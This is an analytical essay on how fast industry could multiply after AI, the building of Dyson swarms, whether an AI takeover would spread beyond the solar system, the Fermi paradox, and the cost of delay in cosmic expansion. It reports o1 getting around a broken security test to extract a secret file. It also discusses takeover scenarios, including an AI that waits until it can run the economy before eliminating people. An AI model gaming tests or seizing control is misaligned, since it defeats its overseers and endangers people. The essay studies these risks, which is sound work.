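The starting mass matters far less than the doubling time. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that starts with as little as 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years. Starting that small adds only 16 doublings to the 48. The machines would at first be controlled remotely from Earth and unable to make all their own parts, then gradually become self-sufficient. With 12 tonnes landed, the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes launched and faster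 manufacturing, it could reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. If that also takes 20 years, the industry doubles about every two years. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), where astronauts stay in charge, the factory produces a large colony within two decades only if it doubles in under a year.

The target could also be the asteroid belt, which has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, so using it would save seven doublings. Half the belt would still provide about 28 grams of collector for every square metre of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. That is more than enough for an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which weighs 8 grams per square metre.

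Later doublings could also be faster. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 5 per cent less time than the one before, all 48 take about 18 years, and the last takes about a month.

### How fast factories could multiply on Earth

No one has built a self-copying factory in space, so the best evidence on doubling times comes from industry on Earth. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect three stages of industrial growth. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with present technology the total stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. In the last stage, machines that build at very small scales might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this last figure on biology and on experience curves,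 which show production getting cheaper each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached the same one-year figure from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, modelled an economy in which robots and computers replace all human labour. If that economy reinvested everything it made, it could double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

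The calculation assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace the workers. The speed comes from reinvesting more of what the economy produces, about four-fifths of which is now consumed.

The first years would be slower, because the present economy makes mostly consumer goods and services and has few robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and then two more to double again. Robot production also suggests a slow start. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Their output doubles every six months, but most buyers want them for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, which do real work, doubles about every eight years.

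Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. These figures assume that human engineers and workers run everything, so they are a better guide to the first years than to later ones.

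Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a conversation with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder has a good answer to the objection that factories can't multiply that fast, but much less to say to people who doubt that AI will replace nearly all physical labour or that governments will let it.

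### A power supply that doubles in weeks

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder asked how much faster industry could grow with better technology. He started with energy because it is among the slowest parts of the present economy to reproduce. If a power system takes T days to generate the energy used to build it, it can't grow faster than 1/T per day, or double in less than 0.69 × T days. Solar power today takes about a year to generate that energy.

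Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last 25 years. Binder designed one to last a year. It is a plastic film, with a mass of about 100 grams per square metre, that machines unroll across the ground and staple down. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it 1,000 kilometres. The whole system takes 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

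The factories that make it also take energy to build, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has had to earn that energy back. Binder's estimate comes down to

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day and 154 stands for the energy tied up in factories. Solving it gives g ≈ 0.054, a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing and construction raise that to 16. His four designs, which differ in storage and cable length, range from 9 to 23 days.

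This is a limit on one sector rather than a forecast for the whole economy. Binder thinks mining and smelting could nearly keep up, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which need longer supply chains. The design also relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at this scale, and on a battery catalyst that must last a year, though tests have run for only hundreds of hours.

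Binder's system is also designed for Earth. Space has no night or rain, so collectors there could do without batteries and moisture barriers. But about half of the energy used to make a panel goes into its plastic sheets, and the Moon and Mercury have very little carbon to make them from. Shipping would also take longer. Binder's doubling times stay under about a month even if every shipment between factories takes 12 days, whereas the OSIRIS-REx probe took over two years to reach its asteroid.

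### The estimates nobody has made

In a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, JS Denain and Anson Ho argued that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. They called the second question "the missing half" of the debate, and Binder's solar design was the only public example they could find of work on it. They find it plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly after automating AI research, but it does not follow that a large supply of excellent researchers could produce a Dyson swarm in a couple of years.

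One proposed method starts by picking one technology and defining it exactly, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local material and launches the copies. The researcher then states what the AI can do, for instance replace any remote worker while running on a single advanced chip, and estimates how long that AI would need to develop the technology.

Denain and Ho argue that weaker AI gives a useful lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, even if nobody can predict what it would do. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could develop the technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. They also point out that this kind of engineering on paper has worked before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. They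 admit to choosing successes, and the example also supports the sceptics, because Tsiolkovsky was right about the physics but could not tell when the rocket would fly.

The criticism applies fully to the 31-year schedule, which does not cover the years before the first square kilometre of panels. It also applies to Cotra's figure of a year or two, for which no comparable calculation exists.

### Heat, materials, supply chains and experiments

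Heat could ruin the plan to dismantle Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan delivers about ten times the energy needed to lift the planet's rock into space, most of it in the last four years. That averages nearly two billion watts per square metre of Mercury's surface, about 30 times what the Sun's surface emits per square metre, and it would boil everything on the ground. The only heat problem they mention is cooling the planet's core.

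The plan might still work with changes. Factories could refine the rock in orbit, so only the launchers would need power on the ground. If the launchers lost a tenth of that power as heat, the departing rock could in principle carry the heat away, becoming several hundred degrees hotter. All this is easier with small asteroids, because they have far more surface for their mass and machines can work on thousands of them at once. This is a good reason to expect the first swarm to come from asteroids.

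Scarce elements would force redesigns before they stopped growth. Binder calculates that his panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, about five times present human energy use. Tin would run short at about ten times that level, and copper would last until panels covered much of the land. But seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other cell designs need no caesium. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, he estimates that doubling or tripling the equipment costs of copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would barely slow growth. Oil could slow it more, because building an economy four times the present size with today's methods would nearly exhaust the supply, and switching to solar power at today's costs would stretch the doubling time towards two years.

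Supply chains are a harder limit, especially for computer chips. A commenter on Binder's analysis thought chip-making might be the main bottleneck, if not for the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so extra chip plants can be built early to make up for long lead times. The commenter was not convinced that money could expand such a complicated industry that fast. Neither had studied the chip industry in detail, and how fast it can grow may be the most important open question about growth on Earth.

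The problem is worse in space. A young industry on the Moon can import its chips, just as Binder's economy on Earth can use human workers for the few tasks robots can't do. But imports would fall short long before the industry grew to the size of a planet. If it needed only one part in a million of its mass from Earth, and rockets delivered a million tonnes a year, supplying an industry as massive as Mercury would take over 300 million years. So a swarm-building industry has to make practically everything itself, including chips and the machines that make them. Metzger and colleagues count on industry reaching this self-sufficiency gradually.

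Experiments also take time, and a factory that has to run for years without spare parts is among the slowest things to test. Engineers can speed up tests of components by running them harder and faster than in normal use, but at some point they have to leave a whole factory alone and see what breaks. The Moon is the obvious place to do that because it is three days away by rocket and close enough for remote control.

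### Which view each speed favours

The changeover on Earth would probably take about five years, and the first self-sufficient factory in space some years more. If doubling times then shrank from a year to a month, as in the 18-year example, a full swarm would arrive roughly 25 to 30 years after AI could do all human work. A superintelligence might get there much sooner by inventing better machines at the start. Cotra's figure of one or two years would require nearly everything to go right: tiny replicators, doublings in weeks and almost no failed experiments.

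The table shows how long power supply would take to grow 300-fold, to roughly the amount Binder's panels would produce if they covered all the land on Earth.

| Doubling time of industry | 300-fold growth on Earth | From a million tonnes to Mercury's mass | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month or less | 8 months or less | 4 years or less | The Sun's energy decides. Industry outgrows the Earth before rivals can settle matters there, and a lead of months wins almost everything |
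| A month to two years | 8 months to 16 years | 4 to 96 years | The Earth decides if know-how spreads slowly. If it spreads quickly, rivals reach space together and may end up sharing the Sun |
| More than two years | More than 16 years | More than 96 years | The stars matter most. Several powers coexist for generations, and small probes may leave before anyone has a swarm |

All three rows assume that AI has not already produced a winner by other means. An AI that takes over existing governments, armies and factories doesn't need industry to double. Slow industrial growth would even help it, because nobody could leave the solar system for a long time. The case that the outcome will be decided on Earth is therefore strongest when software improves quickly but industry grows slowly.

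Several measurements could narrow the range within a few years. On Earth, the most useful would be how long a robot factory and its suppliers take to produce the equipment for a second factory. Annual output of precision reducers and the time needed to build a chip plant would give earlier hints. Researchers could also test Binder's film outdoors for a year. In space, the most useful measurement would be the share of its own mass that a lunar plant can make from local material, and how fast that share rises towards 100 per cent. The size of the smallest machine that can copy itself from raw rock would show whether probes are likely to leave before or after a swarm is built. Denain and Ho's exercise would be cheap to run now, and engineers could test its predictions on ordinary hardware by comparing how many physical prototypes teams need with and without the best AI.

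## Whether a failed transition would stay in the solar system

The harm from a failed transition stays in the solar system only if nothing that survives it ever leaves. That condition is hard to meet because leaving can take little energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10^13 joules. One square kilometre of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun catches that much sunlight in about nine hours. The probe would take more than 400 years to reach Proxima Centauri, but a machine can wait that long.

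### Who or what survives

If humans and their machines all perish, the harm stays in the solar system. This is most likely if the disaster comes early, while machines still depend on people. If an engineered pathogen killed everyone today, power stations would stop within days or weeks, and every AI would stop with them. If the same pathogen spread after robots could run mines, power stations and chip plants, the AI systems would still have a working economy. A clever AI that planned to eliminate people would therefore wait until it could manage without them. So a disaster confined to the solar system is more likely to come from a war, a terrorist or an AI that plans poorly than from a superintelligence carrying out a plan.

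If an AI takes over and survives, it will probably build a growing civilisation of its own, as William MacAskill writes in his Forethought essay on lasting effects. Machines need no air or food and can endure long journeys, so they could spread into space more easily than people could, and they would carry the AI's goals with them.

A small group that seized power could send its values just as far. MacAskill describes fast probes that carry an AI and, on arrival, build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. The group would not need to police distant settlements, because it could design the inhabitants to approve of its rule. MacAskill also thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so spreading their values could be worse than leaving space empty.

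A ruler might instead forbid anyone to leave the solar system, for fear that distant settlers would rebel. The harm would then stay there for as long as the ban lasted. But *How to Make the Future Better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. A ruler who wanted large amounts of anything would have a strong reason to lift the ban, and loyal machines would reduce the risk of rebellion.

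### How an AI takeover could stay local

An AI that took over might want nothing beyond the Earth. According to Ivliev, Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations that leave their big decisions to rational AI may never expand across the galaxy, if the main motives for expansion are prestige and romance. Ivliev answers that a rational AI would still want backups. Even an AI whose only aim was to keep one archive on Earth intact for ever could make the archive safer by storing copies around other stars and watching for aliens who might destroy it. Distant copies of the AI might turn into rivals, but it could reduce that risk by having them check themselves against a stored original.

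In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky doubts that AI development will stop at an AI with modest aims. He imagines that OpenAI builds an AI which escapes into the woods with a solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would call this a failure and build another. Companies also train AI on harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a piece of software and get a secret file as a security test. The software failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test set-up, started a new copy of the software and made it print the file.

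This explains why people would not stop at an easygoing AI, but it explains little about what happens after a takeover. An easygoing AI that had taken over would presumably prevent anyone from building a rival, and no company would be left to replace it. Two of Yudkowsky's other arguments still apply. A lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working one. Training might also give an AI a hundred different goals, and if even one of them is open-ended, the AI can always use a little more energy. This last argument is the most convincing, because an AI with many goals stays in the solar system only if every one of them is limited.

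An AI might also break down. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that most hostile AIs may be unstable. Such an AI's goals might contradict each other, change whenever it examines them, or stop making sense once it learns more about the world. But the AI would have to work well enough to defeat humanity and then break down before it launched a single probe. Depending on how fast industry grows, the breakdown might have to happen within a few years. Any copies or successors the AI had made would have to fail too.

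### Garrett's explanation of the empty sky

Other civilisations may already have gone through such a transition. Astronomers have looked for signs of them for more than 60 years and found none, although the galaxy is old enough for even slow probes to have crossed it many times. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops almost all matter from becoming life that lasts and spreads.

The Manchester astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI could be this filter. He thinks AI advances so much faster than space travel that civilisations meet their most dangerous technology while they still live on one planet. He estimates that they last only 100 to 200 years as radio broadcasters. He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate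 N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy now using radio. The astronomical factors come to about 0.1 a year. Garrett takes an optimistic 0.1 for the chance that life, intelligence and technology all develop, so

N ≈ 0.01 × L

That makes one or two civilisations at any time, and radio searches could easily have missed so few.

Garrett describes a nuclear war, started by AI-run weapons, that destroys both people and machines, and a superintelligence that kills its makers with a virus. Only the war would prevent expansion beyond the solar system. A superintelligence that outlived its makers could still spread, and Garrett writes that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to doing so. In an article for The Conversation, he says that competing military AIs might destroy all of civilisation, including themselves.

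The standard objection is Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis (2015) quotes this in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* and concludes that the more confident you are that most civilisations like ours end in disaster, the less you should believe that hostile AI is the main cause, since we would see the AIs. If you think hostile AI is the main danger, you should conclude that very few civilisations get as far as ours.

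Garrett's formula, N = 0.01L, implies that a new civilisation appears in the Milky Way about once a century, or 50 million times over five billion years. If one in a million had left behind an AI that spread, this would have happened 50 times in our galaxy. Garrett's filter would have to be more reliable than that, and wars and accidents don't seem nearly reliable enough. He could assume that life or intelligence is much rarer, as many biologists do, but then we would expect an empty sky even without AI.

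An AI civilisation might be hard to see. Ivliev expects any that exist to build small probes and modest local workshops rather than Dyson swarms, and to spread to all the stars within their reach in about ten million years. But he expects that some of their probes would have come to the solar system. Since nobody has found one, he concludes that probably no long-lived civilisation with self-sustaining industry in space has arisen within reach of us.

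### What Hanson's model adds

Hanson later gave a reason why a hostile AI might not be visible after all. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only where they meet one another. A grabby civilisation could consist of aliens or of the AI that replaced them.

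Suppose an expanding civilisation starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 99 per cent of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, its first light reaches us after a billion years and its ships arrive ten million years later. If it spread at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years of warning. Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it's too late* explains that if such civilisations spread very fast, nearly everyone who looks at the sky will see no sign of them, because they arrive so soon after they become visible.

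Hanson and colleagues wanted to explain why humans appeared so early. If intelligent life needs six very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet completes them all in time T grows as T^6, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years. If their planets can support life, nearly all intelligent species should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that grabby civilisations will have filled the universe by then, so new intelligent species can only evolve early.

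The model has only three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by assuming that today is a typical date for one to start. Because we see none, they infer that these civilisations expand quickly, and they estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If our descendants expand too, they would meet others in 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilisation would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies.

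Some critics reject the idea of hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a model without them. Its only inputs are the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading machines, the machines' speed, and the earliest date they could appear. If the machines could appear from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, they would fill half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

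Kipping's result is an even bigger problem for Garrett's argument. With 50 million civilisations in each galaxy, a million galaxies would have produced 50 trillion. If more than one in 50 trillion had left behind an AI that spread at a tenth of the speed of light, such AIs would fill over half the universe.

Nobody like us could exist in the full part, however, so the fact that we exist is weak evidence that the universe is mostly empty. Kipping considers a rule that favours possible universes with more observers in them. Suppose observers arise in proportion to the launch rate λ, and a share e^(−kλ) of the universe is still unfilled, where k is a constant. The number of observers is then proportional to

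λ × e^(−kλ)

This is largest when kλ = 1, where the universe is 63 per cent full. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way. Still, the sky could be empty even if AI takeovers nearly always spread, as long as civilisations that get far enough to have one are very rare.

### Who would use the stars instead

Even if everyone on Earth dies, aliens or another species from Earth might eventually use the stars near us. MacAskill thinks that if humans die out but most other mammals survive, the chance that another species develops intelligence and rebuilds civilisation is more than 50 per cent. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so. If no species on Earth does, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens eventually settle our part of the universe.

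The chance that nobody replaces us is then

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

Preventing extinction makes the difference between a civilisation and none in only a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, it changes only who the civilisation is. If all civilisations are worth the same, preventing extinction is worth 75 per cent less for the far future than it seems when we ignore replacements. (It is worth just as much to the people whose lives it saves.)

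Treating a replacement civilisation as equal in worth to a human one is a large assumption. If it is worth w times as much, the value of preventing extinction is 1 − 0.75w times the original estimate.

| Worth of a replacement civilisation, compared with a human one | Value of preventing extinction, compared with the estimate that ignores replacements |
|---|---|
| As bad as the human one is good | 175% |
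| Nothing | 100% |
| Half as much | 62.5% |
| The same | 25% |
| A third more | 0 |

MacAskill proposes that people who think nobody can predict the far future should value futures shaped by humans, aliens and other species equally. He suspects most of his readers expect aliens and other species to do worse than humans.

The probabilities are just as open to doubt. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, MacAskill warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that another species rebuilds, the reduction is 55 per cent. That chance would be much higher if the cause were a pathogen that infects only humans.

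Multiplying separate estimates of the two chances would also be a mistake, because both depend on how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose intelligence is either easy to evolve, so that each kind of replacement has a 90 per cent chance, or hard, so that each has a 10 per cent chance. If both possibilities are equally likely, each kind of replacement has a 50 per cent chance overall. Multiplying would then give a 25 per cent chance that neither appears, but the correct figure is 41 per cent. MacAskill avoids this mistake by estimating the chance of aliens assuming that the Earth stays empty.

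Aliens matter less to the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future that survivors would have. MacAskill's 50 per cent chance of aliens draws partly on Hanson's model, in which aliens would also limit the expansion of a surviving humanity. In that model, our descendants would get at most 30 million of the ten billion or so galaxies within reach. A 50 per cent chance of such aliens therefore roughly halves the value of improving humanity's future too. Relative to that work, the value of preventing extinction falls by about 50 per cent instead of 75, because only the reduction due to other species on Earth still counts.

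*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a much higher figure for aliens alone, but only by assuming evidential decision theory, an unusual theory of decision-making. The essay's best guess is that others would take 84 per cent of what humanity would have used, and its cautious estimate is 64 per cent. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what exact copies of you elsewhere in a vast universe are choosing. Universes with many civilisations contain more of these copies, so they count for more, and in those universes another civilisation is usually there to take what humans leave. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of your choice. It gives most weight to nearly empty universes, where humans have the most to gain, and the essay concludes that under this theory the idea that aliens would recover most of these resources is mostly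 wrong.

An AI takeover would change this calculation because the AI civilisation would itself replace ours. MacAskill thinks it would plausibly keep aliens out, and it would have little reason to let another species build a rival on Earth. If all civilisations were equally valuable, a takeover would not reduce the value of the far future, however terrible it was for the people alive at the time.

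Few people who worry about AI would accept that. They might reply that another evolved species would probably feel pleasure and pain, whereas an AI might feel nothing. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that nobody can compare civilisations in the far future. MacAskill argues that people who make such comparisons should also be willing to compare one human future with another, such as a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China.

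### Whether an AI would leave people the Earth

Some people hope that an AI takeover would spare the Earth, even if the AI took everything else. The Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence with the rest of the solar system would lose little by leaving the Earth alone.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay on sunlight to refute the idea that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's light, about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Similarly, a superintelligence that left a gap in its Dyson swarm for the Earth would have slightly less energy for everything it wanted, so it would need a reason to leave one.

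Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But the law assumes that both will go on existing, and it doesn't guarantee that people could use the Earth's sunlight to make anything an AI would value more than the sunlight itself. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work often wasn't worth enough to pay for their hay, and people sent them to glue factories.

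The argument that an AI would spare people because it would give up so little by doing so is stronger if the AI cares about them a little. Companies train AI on human writing and try to make it value human life. Suppose they mostly fail, and the AI gives human survival one millionth of the weight of everything else it could do with the Sun's energy. Human survival would still be worth about 2,000 times as much to the AI as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky points out that keeping people alive could take much less energy than that, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of that sunlight.

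His essay doesn't refute this argument or claim to. He limits his conclusion to superintelligences that "don't care about you", and argues separately that nobody knows how to make them care. He adds that even if Arnault gave away his money at random, $77 at a time, the money would run out long before he got to most of the things he could spend it on. But humans are not a random cause for an AI that people built and trained. Still, an AI that cared only slightly about humans might do very little for them. It could satisfy that concern with a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, or with a record of the human genome.

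At the start, nearly everything the AI has would also be on the Earth, including every mine, factory and power station. Until industry in space can support itself, leaving the planet alone would mean giving these up. The AI would have to limit its use of the Earth when it had the fewest resources and perhaps still had rivals. Otherwise, its waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable.

Later, to keep people safe, the AI would have to direct the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth as well as leave a gap for sunlight. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would give off about as much power in infrared as the Sun now gives off in light, so the Earth would get its usual amount of energy from the swarm alone. Sunlight through the gap would double that amount and warm the planet by about 50°C.

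An AI that spread to other galaxies would give up an even smaller share of its resources by leaving people the whole solar system, since the Sun is one of perhaps 10^21 stars within reach. But it would need the Sun before any of the others. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and an AI might want that matter as well as the light. It could use the Sun's energy to launch its probes and then leave the Sun to people, if they had some other way to survive in the meantime. If it took the Sun apart, it would have to light and warm the Earth artificially for as long as anyone lived there.

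Even a generous AI might leave people nothing beyond Earth. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligence that conserves humans, as people have conserved giant pandas, but creates a future of almost no value. Although humans survive, the paper counts this as an existential catastrophe because humanity has lost nearly all its potential.

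## One solar system against billions of galaxies

The size of that potential depends first on how much of the universe anything from Earth could ever reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates this limit for the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating.

### Why cosmic expansion sets a limit

Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group. Beyond the group, expanding space carries galaxies apart, and in the long run the distances between them will double about every 12 billion years.

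Imagine following a beam of light from Earth on a map that shows where the galaxies are now. In its first year, the beam advances one light-year on the map. Once distances have doubled, a year's travel advances it only half a light-year on the map, and once they have doubled again, only a quarter. The steps keep shrinking, so they add up to a finite distance. If the doubling time were already a steady 12 billion years, the total would be

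12 / ln 2 ≈ 17.3 billion light-years

Because space is expanding, a ship leaving today could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. If it had to return or radio home, its range would be half that.

Ord calculates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie within the limit, and rounds this to 20 billion because nobody knows how many small, faint ones there are. Other estimates are closer to 10 billion. The galaxies within the limit contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Astronomers can see much further than this, and more than 95 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe are permanently out of reach.

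### What a year of delay costs

The limit of the reachable universe is 16.5 billion light-years away and moves about one light-year closer each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion. The loss amounts to about three galaxies a year.

| Delay before leaving | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
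|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the Local Group |

Speed matters far more than an early start. Armstrong and Sandberg counted the galaxies that probes could reach if they left now and coasted all the way:

| Launch speed, as a share of the speed of light | Greatest distance | Galaxies within reach |
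|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion |

Their counts are lower than Ord's, partly because they include only bright galaxies and partly because a coasting probe gradually slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, as the expansion of space reduces its momentum. A probe that stopped now and then to refuel could keep its average speed close to half the speed of light. It would get about twice as far as the coasting one and, by Ord's count, could reach any one of more than two billion galaxies.

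A civilisation that could launch probes at half the speed of light would therefore do better to wait if it expected to reach 80 per cent of light speed. Waiting 100 million years would put 2 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, but the faster probes would reach more than six times as many galaxies as the slower ones. Ord says a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. A third of that increase would be enough, because the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of speed.

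All these figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. That assumption looks less secure than it did in 2021. *ΛCDM* (2025) describes evidence, at three to four standard deviations, that dark energy varies, based on a survey of more than 20 million galaxies combined with supernovae and the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (November 2026) reported that the final results of another long galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory either.

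Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted the data with a model in which dark energy has recently begun to weaken. The fit gives a 93.8 per cent probability that expansion would eventually stop and reverse. That probability holds only if the model and its starting assumptions are right, and in the single best-fitting version of the model, expansion does not reverse. Part of the apparent weakening might also come from uneven matter rather than a change in dark energy. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a universe with constant dark energy and uneven matter, and one of them measured values consistent with the real survey's.

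If dark energy faded away without reversing the expansion, there would be no limit at 16.5 billion light-years, and less would be lost by waiting. If the universe instead collapsed, there would be a deadline, but even with only a billion years left, a delay of a few years would use up very little of the time.

### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a seemingly overwhelming case for hurrying, which is that stars are shining on empty space when their energy could be supporting people.

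He estimated how many people by considering only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which he took to contain 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second. Simulating a human brain might take 10^17. The supercluster could then run

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 a second. (The exact division gives 3 × 10^28.)

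Bostrom also made an estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, every second of delay would still prevent more than 10^13 lives. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 10^11, a hundredth of that loss.

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible should put avoiding failure ahead of faster technology, because failure would lose even more lives than delay. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster could support 10^38 people for just one billion years, it would hold 10^45 lives in total. Each year of delay would lose 10^36 of them. Raising the risk that nobody ever settles it by one percentage point would lose 10^43 in expectation, as many as ten million years of delay.

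The same calculation with Ord's yearly loss gives a larger figure. Let P be the chance that civilisation gets through its dangers and spreads. A delay of t years costs about t / (5 billion) of whatever it would have reached, so a safety measure that raises P by ΔP is worth a delay of up to about

t = 5 billion × ΔP / P

If the probability of success, P, is close to 1, raising it by one percentage point is worth 50 million years. If P is a half, the same increase is worth about 100 million years, because it makes success 2 per cent more likely than before.

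Bostrom's ten million years and Ord's 50 million measure different losses. The Virgo Cluster, at the heart of the supercluster, is only 50 million light-years away and on Ord's equations will stay within reach for about another 100 billion years, so a delay there wastes fuel rather than galaxies. Bostrom says "over" ten million years because he assumes only that galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of one billion is ten million. Ord thinks the wasted starlight may hardly matter. Stars will turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, while dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7 per cent, so a civilisation that arrived late could still find most of the usable energy.

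The gap between the two figures makes no practical difference. A ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by two in a billion on Ord's figure, or by one in a hundred million on Bostrom's. But if waiting ten years raised the total risk by more than that, perhaps because a war broke out or a less careful developer took the lead, going faster would be better by the same calculation.

Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by delay, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use it for the loss that results if expansion fails or goes wrong.

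### How much the solar system could hold

Bostrom's calculation assumes that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. He says the conclusion still holds if this assumption is loosened somewhat, as long as a large enough part of what matters keeps adding up with each additional life. How much a civilisation would lose by staying around one star depends heavily on that condition.

Take energy as a rough measure of resources. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and Ord puts the starlight of the whole reachable universe at about 4 × 10^46. Let R be the energy a civilisation uses. The value V of its future might grow in any of these ways:

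- In proportion to resources: V = R. Every star counts as much as the first.
- Logarithmically: V = log(1 + R/R0), where R0 is the level at which extra energy starts to matter less. Far above R0, each doubling adds the same amount of value.
- Up to a bound: V = R / (R + B). Value can never exceed 1, and B is the amount of energy that achieves half of that.

The share of the attainable value that the solar system could hold is its V divided by the V of the whole reachable universe:

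| How value grows | Solar system alone | Milky Way alone |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | One part in 10^20 | One part in a billion |
| Logarithmically, with R0 at present human energy use | 40% | 73% |
| Bounded, half achieved with the sunlight that reaches Earth | Practically all | Practically all |
| Bounded, half achieved with the Sun's whole output | 50% | Practically all |
| Bounded, half achieved with the Milky Way's output | One part in 10^11 | 50% |

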